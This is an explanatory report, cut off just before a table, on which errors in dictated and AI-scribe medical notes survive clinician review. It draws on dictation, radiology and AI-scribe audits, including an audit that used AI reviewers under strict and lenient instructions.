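# Which errors in machine-generated medical records are hardest for reviewers to catch

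## How is a machine-generated medical record made, checked and signed?

A clinical note is the written account of a consultation, an operation or a hospital stay that a clinician files in the patient's record. Other clinicians rely on it to treat the patient, and insurers and courts may read it too. Doctors used to write or type these notes themselves. Since the 1980s, speech recognition has let them dictate notes instead. More recently, hospitals and practices have started using AI scribes (or ambient scribes), software that records the consultation itself and drafts the note from it.

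In every version of the process, a clinician is supposed to read the machine's draft note, correct it and approve it for the record as the signed note. Reviewers still miss some errors. To find an error, the reviewer has to compare the draft with another source of information, and the sources available depend on how the draft was made.

### Dictation, with and without a transcriptionist

In back-end speech recognition, a doctor dictates a note and software converts the recording into text. A professional transcriptionist edits the text, with access to the recording, and returns it to the doctor to review and sign. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes through these stages at two American health care organisations. The average dictation lasted just under six minutes and ran to about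 500 words. The edited text came back after a median of an hour and a minute. Doctors then signed it a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes later, though one note waited 146 days. These signing times include the time the text spent waiting, and how long doctors spent reading it is unknown.

The transcriptionist can replay the audio, while the doctor typically relies on the text and a memory of dictating it the day before. The text often differs slightly from what the doctor said, because the transcriptionists made stylistic changes to 83% of the notes. When signing, doctors also added information to 27% of the notes and deleted information from 17%.

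With front-end speech recognition, the doctor dictates straight into the fields of the electronic record, without a transcriptionist, and edits the text before saving it, either while dictating or later. Doctors who edit at once are well placed to catch errors because they spoke the words only seconds earlier. But no second person hears the dictation, and Zhou and colleagues worried that clinicians would miss more errors if they did all the editing themselves, since they are short of time and often skim their notes before signing.

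### AI scribes

Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, trace the AI scribe back to this older transcription software. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, break its operation into five steps:

1. A microphone picks up the conversation between clinician and patient.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that labels who is speaking.
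3. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes a draft note from the transcript, sometimes drawing on the patient's existing record as well.
4. The clinician reviews the draft and approves it.
5. The approved text goes into the electronic record.

The main change from dictation software is the language model. According to Ontario's medical regulator, CPSO, dictation software converts voice to text, whereas a scribe can isolate the medically relevant parts of a conversation and condense them. A doctor who dictates has already decided what belongs in the note, so any word in the draft that differs from the dictation may be an error. A scribe's draft is meant to leave out small talk, reorder the history and turn "my waterworks" into "urinary symptoms". A reviewer therefore has to judge whether each change was fair, and there are far more changes than in a dictated note.

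A scribe also works only from sound, so the doctor has to narrate the findings of a physical examination aloud. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), calls this "a little weird" for anyone new to it. Wachter, quoted in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), also says that typing a note used to bring to mind a question Wachter had not asked. A doctor who reads a finished draft gets less of that prompting.

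The doctor may be able to check the draft against the recording or the transcript, but otherwise has only memory to rely on. Each visit produces a live audio stream, an interim transcript and a draft note, all held by the vendor (Physicians Practice, 2026). The audio and transcript may no longer be available when the doctor reviews the note. O´Kane and colleagues report that retention varies by product and that, for privacy reasons, automatic deletion is the preferred policy where appropriate.

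How well the doctor remembers the consultation depends on when they check the draft. One comparison of scribes that O´Kane and colleagues cite found that a draft was ready about a minute after a 15-minute consultation, so a doctor could check it before seeing the next patient, though many will not. In *Using health AI in the exam room*, an advice page from the American Medical Association, a physician suggests setting aside perhaps 15 minutes to go through the day's notes. By then, many hours have passed since the morning's first patient. For a doctor who saw 20 people, 15 minutes is also only 45 seconds a note, while clinicians in simulation studies needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit one draft.

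### Four kinds of error in one consultation

Take an invented telephone consultation. A 62-year-old man rings his doctor because his ankles have been swelling in the evenings ever since she raised his dose of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, to 10 mg. He is not breathless. His home monitor read 150 over 85 this morning. He mentions that he takes ibuprofen most days for a sore knee, which matters, because ibuprofen can cause swelling and raise blood pressure. The doctor cuts the amlodipine to 5 mg and asks him to ring again in two weeks. The scribe produces this draft:

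> 62-year-old man with ankle swelling since amlodipine increase to 10 mg. No breathlessness. Home blood pressure 115/85. On examination, swelling of both ankles. Plan: reduce amlodipine to 5 mg. Gave advice to seek urgent help for any chest pain. Review in two weeks.

It reads like a competent note, and it contains four errors.

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
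| Omission | The patient takes ibuprofen most days | Nothing |
| Fabrication | Nobody mentioned chest pain | Advice about chest pain |
| Misattribution | The patient described his ankles over the telephone | An examination finding |
| Numeric error | 150/85 | 115/85 |

An omission is something established in the consultation that the note should record but does not. A fabrication, which many studies call a hallucination, is something in the note that the consultation does not support. A misattribution credits a real statement to the wrong person, source or kind of evidence. Here, the swelling is real, but no clinician has seen it. A numeric error is a wrong dose, measurement, age, date or other figure. Fabrications, misattributions and numeric errors are errors of commission, meaning that they leave wrong text for a reader to find, whereas an omission leaves none.

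The boundaries between error types are less clear than in the table. Nobody said "115 over 85", so a strict auditor could classify it as a fabrication, and Zhou and colleagues treated number errors as a special case of inserted, deleted or substituted words. The word "should" in the definition of an omission is a bigger problem, because a doctor who thinks the ibuprofen is trivial would not count its absence as an error. Auditors need a rule for such cases, called a review standard, and two auditors with different standards will get different totals from the same drafts.

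These errors can also enter at different steps. O'Kane and colleagues list wrong numbers and mixed-up speakers among the risks of speech recognition, and invented findings, consent and discussion among the risks of drafting. They list omissions under both. The step matters when a reviewer has the transcript but not the audio. If speech recognition turned 150 into 115, the transcript also contains 115, so checking it will seem to confirm the wrong number. A doctor who checks the transcript will, however, find the ibuprofen if the language model dropped it while drafting.

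### From errors in the draft to errors in the record

An error that is still there in the signed note is a residual error. The number of residual errors depends on how many errors the draft had and on the catch rate, the share of them that the reviewer corrects:

**Residual errors = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)**

The catch rate itself has two parts:

**Catch rate = chance that the reviewer reads the passage × chance that the reviewer notices the error once they have read it**

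Both formulas simplify by assuming that reviewers fix whatever they notice and by ignoring any new mistakes reviewers type in. For an omission, "the passage" means the place where the missing fact belongs. Reading and noticing are still worth separating because they fail for different reasons. A hurried doctor skips passages whatever kind of error is in them, but whether a doctor notices an error in a passage they do read depends much more on the error itself.

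Zhou's dictation study provides rare evidence on whether doctors read notes before signing them, separate from whether they can spot errors. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Such a blank is hard to miss when reading the sentence, yet 16 of the 217 signed notes still had them, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors most likely had not read those passages, though some may have seen the blank and been unable to recall the word. Dividing 16 by 217 would not give the rate of unread passages, because the proper denominator is the number of notes that came back to the doctors with blanks.

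The formulas imply that the most common type of error in the drafts may not be the most common in the signed notes. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 wrong numbers and 40 omissions, and reviewers read 80% of the passages. In the passages they read, they notice 90% of the wrong numbers and 25% of the omissions. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Reviewers would catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the wrong numbers, leaving 28 in the signed notes, and 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the omissions, leaving 32.

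If reviewers are busier and read only 40% of the passages, the same calculation leaves 64 wrong numbers and 36 omissions, so wrong numbers are again the more common error. With these figures, the order switches when reviewers read 75% of the text. The less they read, the more closely the signed record matches the draft. A count of errors in signed notes alone is therefore poor evidence of which errors are hard to catch. Better evidence would be the catch rate for each kind of error, preferably split into its two parts.

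### Who uses AI scribes, and who answers for the note

Most US hospitals now have the technology. In a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals, 73% reported using ambient documentation, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong's *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026). Use by individual doctors is lower. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and this category is wider than scribes. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that only 32% of adopters in one study used their scribe in more than half of their visits. The total volume is still large, with over 4,800 clinicians and more than 3.5 million patient encounters at the Cleveland Clinic alone, according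 to Merlino, Blue and colleagues' *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (2026).

Estimates of how many British general practitioners use AI scribes differ. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners were using one, in an average of 60% of their consultations. In the survey behind *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of 1,003 general practitioners were using one in August 2025. Differences in timing and recruitment may both have contributed to the gap.

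There is much less disagreement about who is responsible for the note. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check a scribe's notes before adding them to the record and holds them responsible for the notes' accuracy. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported that the guidance also recommends extra validation in complex situations such as translation. *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from British Columbia's medical regulator, CPSBC, likewise requires doctors to review the note before it enters the record and holds them responsible for its accuracy. The physician on the American Medical Association's advice page puts "100% of the responsibility" on whoever signs the note.

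These rules concern the signature, which is weak evidence that the doctor read the note. Medical Economics reported that UCSF, where about 70% of physicians use a scribe, has no technical way to confirm that a doctor has read a note before signing it. Wachter doubts that anyone who has just seen 49 perfect drafts will give the fiftieth their full attention.

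## Which errors survived review when doctors dictated their notes?

Doctors were signing machine-generated text for decades before AI scribes, and several research teams have counted the errors they missed. In the most detailed count, Zhou and colleagues took 217 dictated notes and compared the raw transcript, the transcriptionist's edited text and the signed note with the original recording. The recordings date from 2016, so the software's accuracy is mostly of historical interest, but the doctor's job of reading a machine's version and deciding whether to sign it has changed much less.

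### How the team counted errors

The notes came from 144 doctors and consisted of 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries (accounts of a hospital stay) and 59 operative notes. A pharmacy or medical student transcribed each recording again, replaying it at different speeds and checking doubtful passages against the patient's record. Annotators then marked every place where one of the three versions differed from this reference text. They sorted each error by form, such as a dropped or added word, and by subject, such as a drug or a diagnosis. Two practising physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning the error could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or a lawsuit.

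The study compared the text with what the doctor had said, so it did not count a wrong dose that the doctor dictated, or an allergy that the doctor forgot to mention, as an error. A deletion in the study is a word that the doctor spoke but the text lacks, which is narrower than an omission in a scribe's note.

The raw transcripts contained 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after transcriptionists edited the transcripts, and to 0.3 in the signed notes. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% and then to 7.8%. Transcriptionists removed most of the errors, cutting the total from 8,161 to 461, and the doctors cut it to 328.

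The table shows the main kinds of error at each of the three stages, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. The first five rows classify errors by form and the next three by subject, so one error can appear in both groups.

| Kind of error | Raw transcript | After transcriptionist | Signed note | Net removal by transcriptionist | Net removal by doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
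| Nonsense | 574 | 31 | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| Misheard words | 1,489 | 99 | 58 | 93% | 41% |
| Deletions | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| Insertions | 2,200 | 99 | 81 | 96% | 18% |
| Numeric errors | 214 | 12 | 10 | 94% | 17% |
| Drug errors | 186 | 15 | 6 | 92% | 60% |
| Diagnosis errors | 175 | 21 | 18 | 88% | 14% |
| Physical-examination errors | 45 | 15 | 15 | 67% | 0% |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 94% | 29% |
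| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 | 91% | 49% |

### Nonsense mostly went, and readable errors mostly stayed

Doctors removed 61% of the nonsense phrases but only about a fifth of the deletions, insertions and numeric errors. Nonsense is probably easier to notice because a sentence with one word missing or added often still reads well. In one note the doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN for pain", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore gave a fixed schedule for a drug the patient was supposed to take only when in pain. The prescription still looked ordinary, so only someone who remembered or replayed the dictation could tell that a word was missing.

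The transcriptionists' results fit this explanation. They had the audio and removed 93% to 96% of each of the five forms of error, whether or not the text made sense. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the doctors saw only the errors that transcriptionists had already missed or introduced. But the doctors' success still varied far more with the form of error than the transcriptionists' did.

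A passage labeled "nonsense" may still make sense to a reader. The annotators used the label for any substitution so far from the spoken words that no other category fitted. In their example, the software transcribed "follow up in 3 to 5 d" as "neck veins are evaluated", which would look normal in a cardiology note.

The pattern also depends on the type of note. In discharge summaries and operative notes, doctors removed 14 of 20 nonsense errors but only 44 of the other 313 (14%). In office notes, they removed 5 of 11 nonsense errors and 70 of the other 117 (60%), so they were no more likely to remove nonsense than other errors. Office doctors may have read more carefully. The number of office notes containing any error fell from 43 to 22 at signing, while the number of discharge summaries with errors fell only from 46 to 41. Doctors also removed 23 of the 39 deletion errors in office notes,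 so readers can catch some missing words without the audio.

Drug errors are another exception, because many of them read well. Nearly all of them were in discharge summaries, where doctors removed 8 of 14. In the same summaries, doctors did not reduce the total number of physical-examination errors (14) or diagnosis errors (9). One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a doctor sending a patient home has a medication list to compare with the note, whereas an examination finding may exist only in the doctor's memory. All 14 examination errors could also have come from one or two summaries whose authors skipped that section.

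Doctors were better at removing clinically significant errors than other errors. They roughly halved the number of significant errors in every type of note. In discharge summaries, they removed 7 of 13 significant errors but only 25 of the other 182. They were barely better at correcting clinical terms than ordinary English, removing 31% of errors in the former and 28% in the latter. Errors in ordinary English could matter too, because that category included dates and short common words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it may have hidden errors in pronouns and negations, and losing a "no" can reverse a finding.

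### How far the counts can be trusted

All the removal figures are net, so a doctor who corrected three errors and typed a new one counts as having removed two. The zero for physical-examination errors could therefore hide some corrections. That row has only 15 errors and the row for numeric errors has only 12, so a few errors more or less could noticeably change either result.

The annotators also missed errors. In the 33 notes the team used to check agreement, each annotator missed a little over a fifth of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were small changes to ordinary words. The signed notes therefore probably contained more than the 328 errors counted, and the uncounted ones probably left sentences that still read naturally.

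The published tables also disagree about how many errors office notes contained after transcription, with one giving 239 and another 128. Only 128 fits the overall total of 461, so the calculations above use it. With 239, doctors would seem to have removed 78% of the errors in office notes instead of 59%.

### Skipped passages and missed errors

Sixteen signed notes still had blanks that a transcriptionist had marked with question marks, which suggests that doctors skipped some passages. The annotators' scheme put such blanks in a leftover category with a few other things, such as wrong names, and that category held 35 errors when the notes went back to the doctors. If the annotators followed the scheme, at most 35 blanks went back and at least 16 stayed, so by this rough estimate doctors left at least 46% of them unfilled. Zhou and colleagues looked for the same gaps in the patients' later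 records and found none.

Skipped passages cannot be the whole explanation, though. A doctor normally has to read a nonsense phrase to correct it, so the doctors who dictated the discharge summaries and operative notes must have read around 70% or more of the passages containing one. They corrected 13% of deletions. If they read the passages with deletions equally often, they noticed fewer than one in five of the deletions in text they had read. The estimate rests on only 20 nonsense errors, too few to give a reliable percentage, but the wide gap between 70% and 13% suggests that many doctors read past a missing word without noticing it.

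### When clinicians corrected their own dictation

By the end of the project, both health systems had largely moved to front-end dictation. Zhou's *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* describes an experiment in which ten physicians dictated notes about fictional patients while researchers recorded the screen. The recordings showed every correction, so the researchers could measure the share of errors the physicians caught, not just the difference between two versions of a note.

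The physicians corrected 37 of the software's 63 errors (59%), including all eight in medical terms. They corrected only 29 of the other 55 (53%), which included errors in pronouns, articles, punctuation and negations. In interviews afterwards, most of the ten physicians named personal names and drug names as common errors, and only four mentioned pronouns. On the recordings, the most common errors were in short words such as pronouns and articles. The physicians may have been watching for the wrong words, although a misspelt drug name is also easier to spot than a "he" that should be "she".

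Nurses in another study caught far more. In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, by Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022), 70 nurses in three Iranian hospitals dictated admission notes with two Persian speech recognition programs and then corrected the text. They removed 95% of the errors from one program and 97% from the other, but 29% of the notes from the first program and 10% from the second still contained an error.

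Those catch rates are close to the 94% that Zhou's transcriptionists achieved and more than three times the doctors' 29%. The nurses had advantages over doctors signing a routine note. Researchers had asked them to look for errors, and they received raw text from general-purpose software that handled medical vocabulary poorly, so many of its mistakes were probably obvious. Zhou's doctors reviewed their text after someone else had removed the obvious mistakes. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors remain, and the same reviewer can catch a smaller share of them in a cleaner draft.

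In an audit of 100 notes that emergency physicians dictated in 2012, 71 contained at least one error, and 15 had an error that could have affected care. About a tenth of the errors were nonsense, and more than half came from unclear pronunciation. The audit counted only the errors left in the record, so it could not show which ones the doctors had already corrected.

*Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) compared dictation with typing. Thirty-five emergency doctors in Sydney did standard tasks in a commercial record system, such as adding a diagnosis, ordering a test or writing a discharge note. Each doctor did one simple and one complex task by keyboard and one of each by voice. Excluding typographical errors, the researchers counted 26 errors with the keyboard and 137 with speech recognition. They judged that 9 of the typed errors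 and 43 of the dictated ones could have caused major harm.

This experiment repeated an earlier one, in which the counts were 32 and 138. Between the two, the team fixed faulty voice commands, an unreliable network and other technical problems, but the totals barely changed.

In Zhou's study, by contrast, the filmed physicians left 57 errors in their typed notes and 30 in their dictated ones, although the difference could have been due to chance. Differences in the tasks may explain the disagreement. Hodgson's doctors used speech to operate the record system as well as to write, and the researchers traced 98 of the errors in the voice tasks at least partly to the technology. The list of problems from the first experiment also included mistakes that users had already corrected. The Sydney figures are therefore better evidence of how many errors dictation produces than of how many survive review.

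### What auditors found in signed radiology reports

Radiologists adopted speech recognition early, and many edit and sign their own reports. Leslie Quint and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined 256 CT reports, along with the scans, for patients whom specialists had discussed at cancer meetings. They found 96 errors that could mislead or confuse a reader, in 59 of the reports (Keen, 2009, *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*). The most common were wrong words (31), nonsense phrases (19) and missing words (16).

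Sarah Basma and colleagues in Toronto compared breast imaging reports made with speech recognition to reports that a transcriptionist typed from dictation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, 23% of the 308 speech recognition reports had a major error, compared with 4% of the 307 typed ones. The speech recognition reports contained 85 major errors, including 22 substituted words, 18 added words, 10 omitted words and 6 nonsense phrases. Two more involved a missing or added "no".

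Nonsense made up a fifth of the errors in Quint's Michigan reports, 7% in Basma's and 4% in Zhou's signed notes. Its survival in the Michigan reports suggests that some radiologists signed them without reading them. The auditors' method may also have raised its share, because auditors can spot nonsense on the page but need the recording or the scan to discover that a plausible word is wrong. Zhou's annotators had the recordings, and their share of nonsense was the lowest of the three.

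A much larger audit shows how strongly the definition of a serious error can affect the count. Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, analysed 213,977 signed reports by 147 radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, which transcriptionists had proofread over 40 months. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports but "material" errors in only 1.9%, less than a tenth of the rate of serious errors in Michigan or Toronto. An error was material only if the transcriptionist could not readily work out the intended meaning. That definition would exclude many of the errors most likely to get past the author, such as "fracture of the left wrist" when the right wrist is broken, because the meaning seems clear. Including plain X-rays, which had far fewer errors than CT and MRI reports, would also have lowered the Mayo rate.

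Reviewers who have the images often correct the words "left" and "right". At University Hospital Basel, junior radiologists dictate a report, go through the case with a senior colleague and correct the text before a senior radiologist signs it off. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, logged every word that the seniors changed in 78,625 of these reports. The words they changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". These four made up as much as 9.7% of all changes in a section of the report, out of a vocabulary of nearly 20,000 words.

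In German, "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, which differ by a single sound, and confusing them can turn "no bleeding" into "a bleeding". Since *eine* also means "a", some of the edits between the two words must have been rewording. Edits that swapped left and right are less likely to have been. The juniors had already reviewed these reports, but a sentence that names the wrong side still reads normally.

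The Basel data also suggest that tidier drafts do little to prevent this kind of mistake. In the sections of the department that used standard templates, seniors changed 0.2 words per report in the description of findings, compared with 2.0 where radiologists wrote freely, but the four words they changed most often were the same.

In Michigan, 18% of reports signed by both a trainee and a senior radiologist had significant errors, compared with 24% of those signed by a senior radiologist alone. The senior radiologists were largely unaware of how common errors were. Of the 88 who answered a survey, 55 thought no more than a tenth of their department's reports contained a confusing error. One colleague then checked 100 of their own reports and found significant errors in 25. Quint thought this lack of awareness probably contributed to the high error rate.

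Basma and colleagues repeated a suggestion that radiologists might catch more errors by rereading a report 6 to 24 hours after dictating it. Doctors who edit immediately may see the words they expect instead of the words on the page. The doctors in Zhou's study waited a median of nearly 24 hours and still left most of the remaining errors in place, so a delay doesn't guarantee that doctors will catch them.

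### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

The software has changed since these studies, but published evidence has not kept up with the products. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviewed 32 studies published between 2008 and 2025. It reports that modern systems can approach human accuracy in ideal conditions but give much less consistent results in clinical practice. Its figure for general dictation, 7.4 errors per 100 words, comes from Zhou and dates from 2016, so it should not be taken as the error rate of a dictation product bought in 2026.

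The review also mislabels some of its most alarming numbers. The 71% for emergency notes and 97% to 98% for nursing notes are the shares of notes with at least one error, but the review lists them as word error rates, the share of words that the software gets wrong. The nursing software got about 97% of words right, but nearly every note still contained a mistake because each note has many words.

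The software makes more errors with conversation than with dictation. Atiku and colleagues give an error rate of about 25% for mental health sessions, and cite an earlier review that found rates above 50% in some conversations with several speakers. Commercial systems generally did better than open-source ones such as Whisper, but all of them needed human correction. The software got some drug names wrong almost every time, and it made disproportionately many errors with Black speakers.

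In one evaluation, systems from Google and Amazon misrecognised more than 90% of very short sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no), usually by dropping or distorting them. Doctors don't need these sounds when dictating notes, but in a recorded consultation a patient may answer a question about chest pain with only "uh-uh". If the software drops that answer, the transcript contains the question and no reply.

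## What errors do AI scribes put into draft notes, and why do the counts disagree?

An auditor can check a dictated note against the words the doctor spoke. Doctors don't dictate an AI scribe's note, so its auditor has to decide what a good note of the consultation would contain and then look for differences. Research teams have done this in several ways, and their results are hard to reconcile. Omissions make up more than half of the errors in most published audits, but 23% in a large audit from August 2026.

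Most safety studies of scribes use simulated visits, as Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*. Simulation lets researchers test several products on the same conversation and know exactly what each speaker said, but real conversations vary more than scripted ones.

### Audits by human reviewers

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial scribes ran. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two researchers sorted the errors into types.

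The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes, an average of 2.9 per note across all 44. The two products had similar totals, 66 for product A and 61 for product B, but the mix of errors differed. Omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's. A quarter of product B's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text, compared with 6% of product A's. The team applied the same method to both products, so much of this gap probably reflects a real difference between the drafts.

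These 127 errors are only the ones the residents noticed. The residents had just read the script aloud, so they were much better placed to catch errors than a doctor at the end of a clinic, but they may still have overlooked some omissions.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes, four commercial and one free. They graded each note against a list of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up for the case. Graders looked for each fact in turn, so they relied less on what they happened to notice and could easily find omissions. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the facts, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free scribe omitted or misreported 46.1% of the facts, while the commercial ones ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%. All five scribes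 recorded the same fact correctly only 35.8% of the time. This team also reported no competing interests.

Anderson and colleagues counted an average of 16.4 errors per note, more than five times as many as Biro. The two studies covered different visits and products, but checking a list of facts probably also turns up many small omissions that a reader would pass over. The published confidence interval for the 16.4 average is 9 to 11, so at least one of these numbers is wrong or mislabelled.

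The same team compared the commercial scribes' transcripts with professional ones. The transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, and about a fifth of them, or roughly three per visit, did. Most of the errors in the notes therefore probably arose when the language model wrote the draft.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes sentence by sentence, with two doctors assigned to each note and a senior clinician to settle disagreements. The doctors found fabrications in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%). Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note lacked. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI and started from the company's own product prompts. The notes came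 from a 2023 version of GPT-4 under the various set-ups the company was testing, so the rates do not describe any finished product.

The omission rate was a little over twice the fabrication rate. But omissions were measured as a percentage of transcript sentences and fabrications as a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences. By count, omissions made up 90% of the errors, an even higher share than in the audits by Biro and Anderson.

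Counting by sentence also makes fabrications look rare. If each of the 191 fabricated sentences were in a different note, 42% of the notes would contain one. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest matches Asgari's rate per sentence, but the same data could give a much higher rate per note.

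Error counts differ between audits partly because the drafts themselves differ. Asgari and colleagues tried different prompts on the same 25 consultations and counted "major" omissions, those that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. One prompt produced 24 major omissions, and a revised version produced 10. The number rose to 47 when the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, a step meant to organise the details precisely.

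Overall quality ratings can hide such differences. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes of six scribes as good to excellent in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, but none of the scribes consistently produced error-free notes. Missing information was again among the common errors.

### A census of three scribes

The August 2026 audit, *One note in three* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), used AI models to find errors as well as to judge them. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though they used none of the company's products to count the errors. They call their audit a census because they searched every note for every kind of error on their list. It had three stages:

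1. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. These comprised 57 recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.
2. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, compared every note with its transcript in twelve separate discovery passes. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as wrong doses or omissions, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to go further.
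3. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each candidate. Their instructions were to refute it if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

Only 618 of the candidate errors, about one in ten, were verified. They came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues declined to rank the products, partly because one received transcripts while the other two received audio.

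None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and some of the errors were invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented. Without those errors, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%. That figure is only a rough estimate for scribes connected to a hospital's records, because they could make other mistakes when the record and the conversation disagree.

The census used the same four main classes as Biro, with very different results. Wrong output, meaning an incorrect version of something in the consultation, made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1%, and irrelevant or misplaced text 7.4%. The remaining 6.6% did not fit any class. Several passes could report the same error, so the findings include duplicates and the shares depend partly on how often the passes overlapped. The team grouped the 618 findings into about 265 distinct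 errors.

Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had accepted. A doctor on the research team judged 20 of 21 accepted candidates to be genuine errors, and an independent clinician judged 12 of 12 to be genuine. But the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine. Either the AI reviewers rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept any error suggested to them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this check which explanation is right.

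### Changing only the instruction

The instruction to refute candidate errors is a review standard, and Fox and colleagues measured how much it affected the count. They reran Claude Opus 5 on 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, using a lenient instruction but the same evidence and settings.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject any candidate that was clinically immaterial, or that was a paraphrase, a justified clinical inference or a normal documentation convention. It also had to reject any candidate it was unsure about. Under the lenient instruction, it had to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

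The share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The table also shows results for GPT-5.5 alone and for the full panel of both reviewers and the third model that settled their disagreements.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
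| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

A vendor could therefore truthfully report that either 28% or 97% of these notes contained an error. The lenient review accepted all 134 errors that the full panel had accepted, plus another 889. Even under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

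Compared with the other instruction, the lenient one requires less proof of an error and also includes minor errors and matters of documentation practice. The experiment cannot show which of these differences had the most effect, and there is no independent answer key to show which count is more accurate.

Changing one rule for what counts as an error can have a large effect on the error rate. In a test that Fox and colleagues cite, Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who work for a clinical documentation vendor, stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as hallucinations. The rate of flagged content in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

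The review standard explains less of the disagreement about omissions. Omissions made up 22% to 34% of the accepted errors in all four reviews, far below the 54% to 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues use for comparison. Only 31% of the 1,295 candidate errors were omissions, so accepting every candidate would have given a share of 31%.

Much of the remaining gap may come from how the auditors searched. Ten of the eleven targeted passes in the census looked for something other than omissions, so its method favours finding errors of commission. Anderson's graders worked from a list of facts that each note should contain. This favours finding omissions, because a grader can check the note for every fact on the list but could easily overlook an invented statement about something that is not on it.

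The products may also have changed. The census used notes from June and August 2026, while Anderson and colleagues tested their scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. Newer scribes may omit less, but no published audit has applied the same method to both generations.

The counts disagree less when they are of notes with errors rather than of individual errors. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, close to the 18% in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians assessed their own AI drafts.

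### Why wrong doses survive a strict review and omissions do not

The strict reviewers accepted some kinds of candidate much more often than others. This table gives the results for the main kinds across the whole census.

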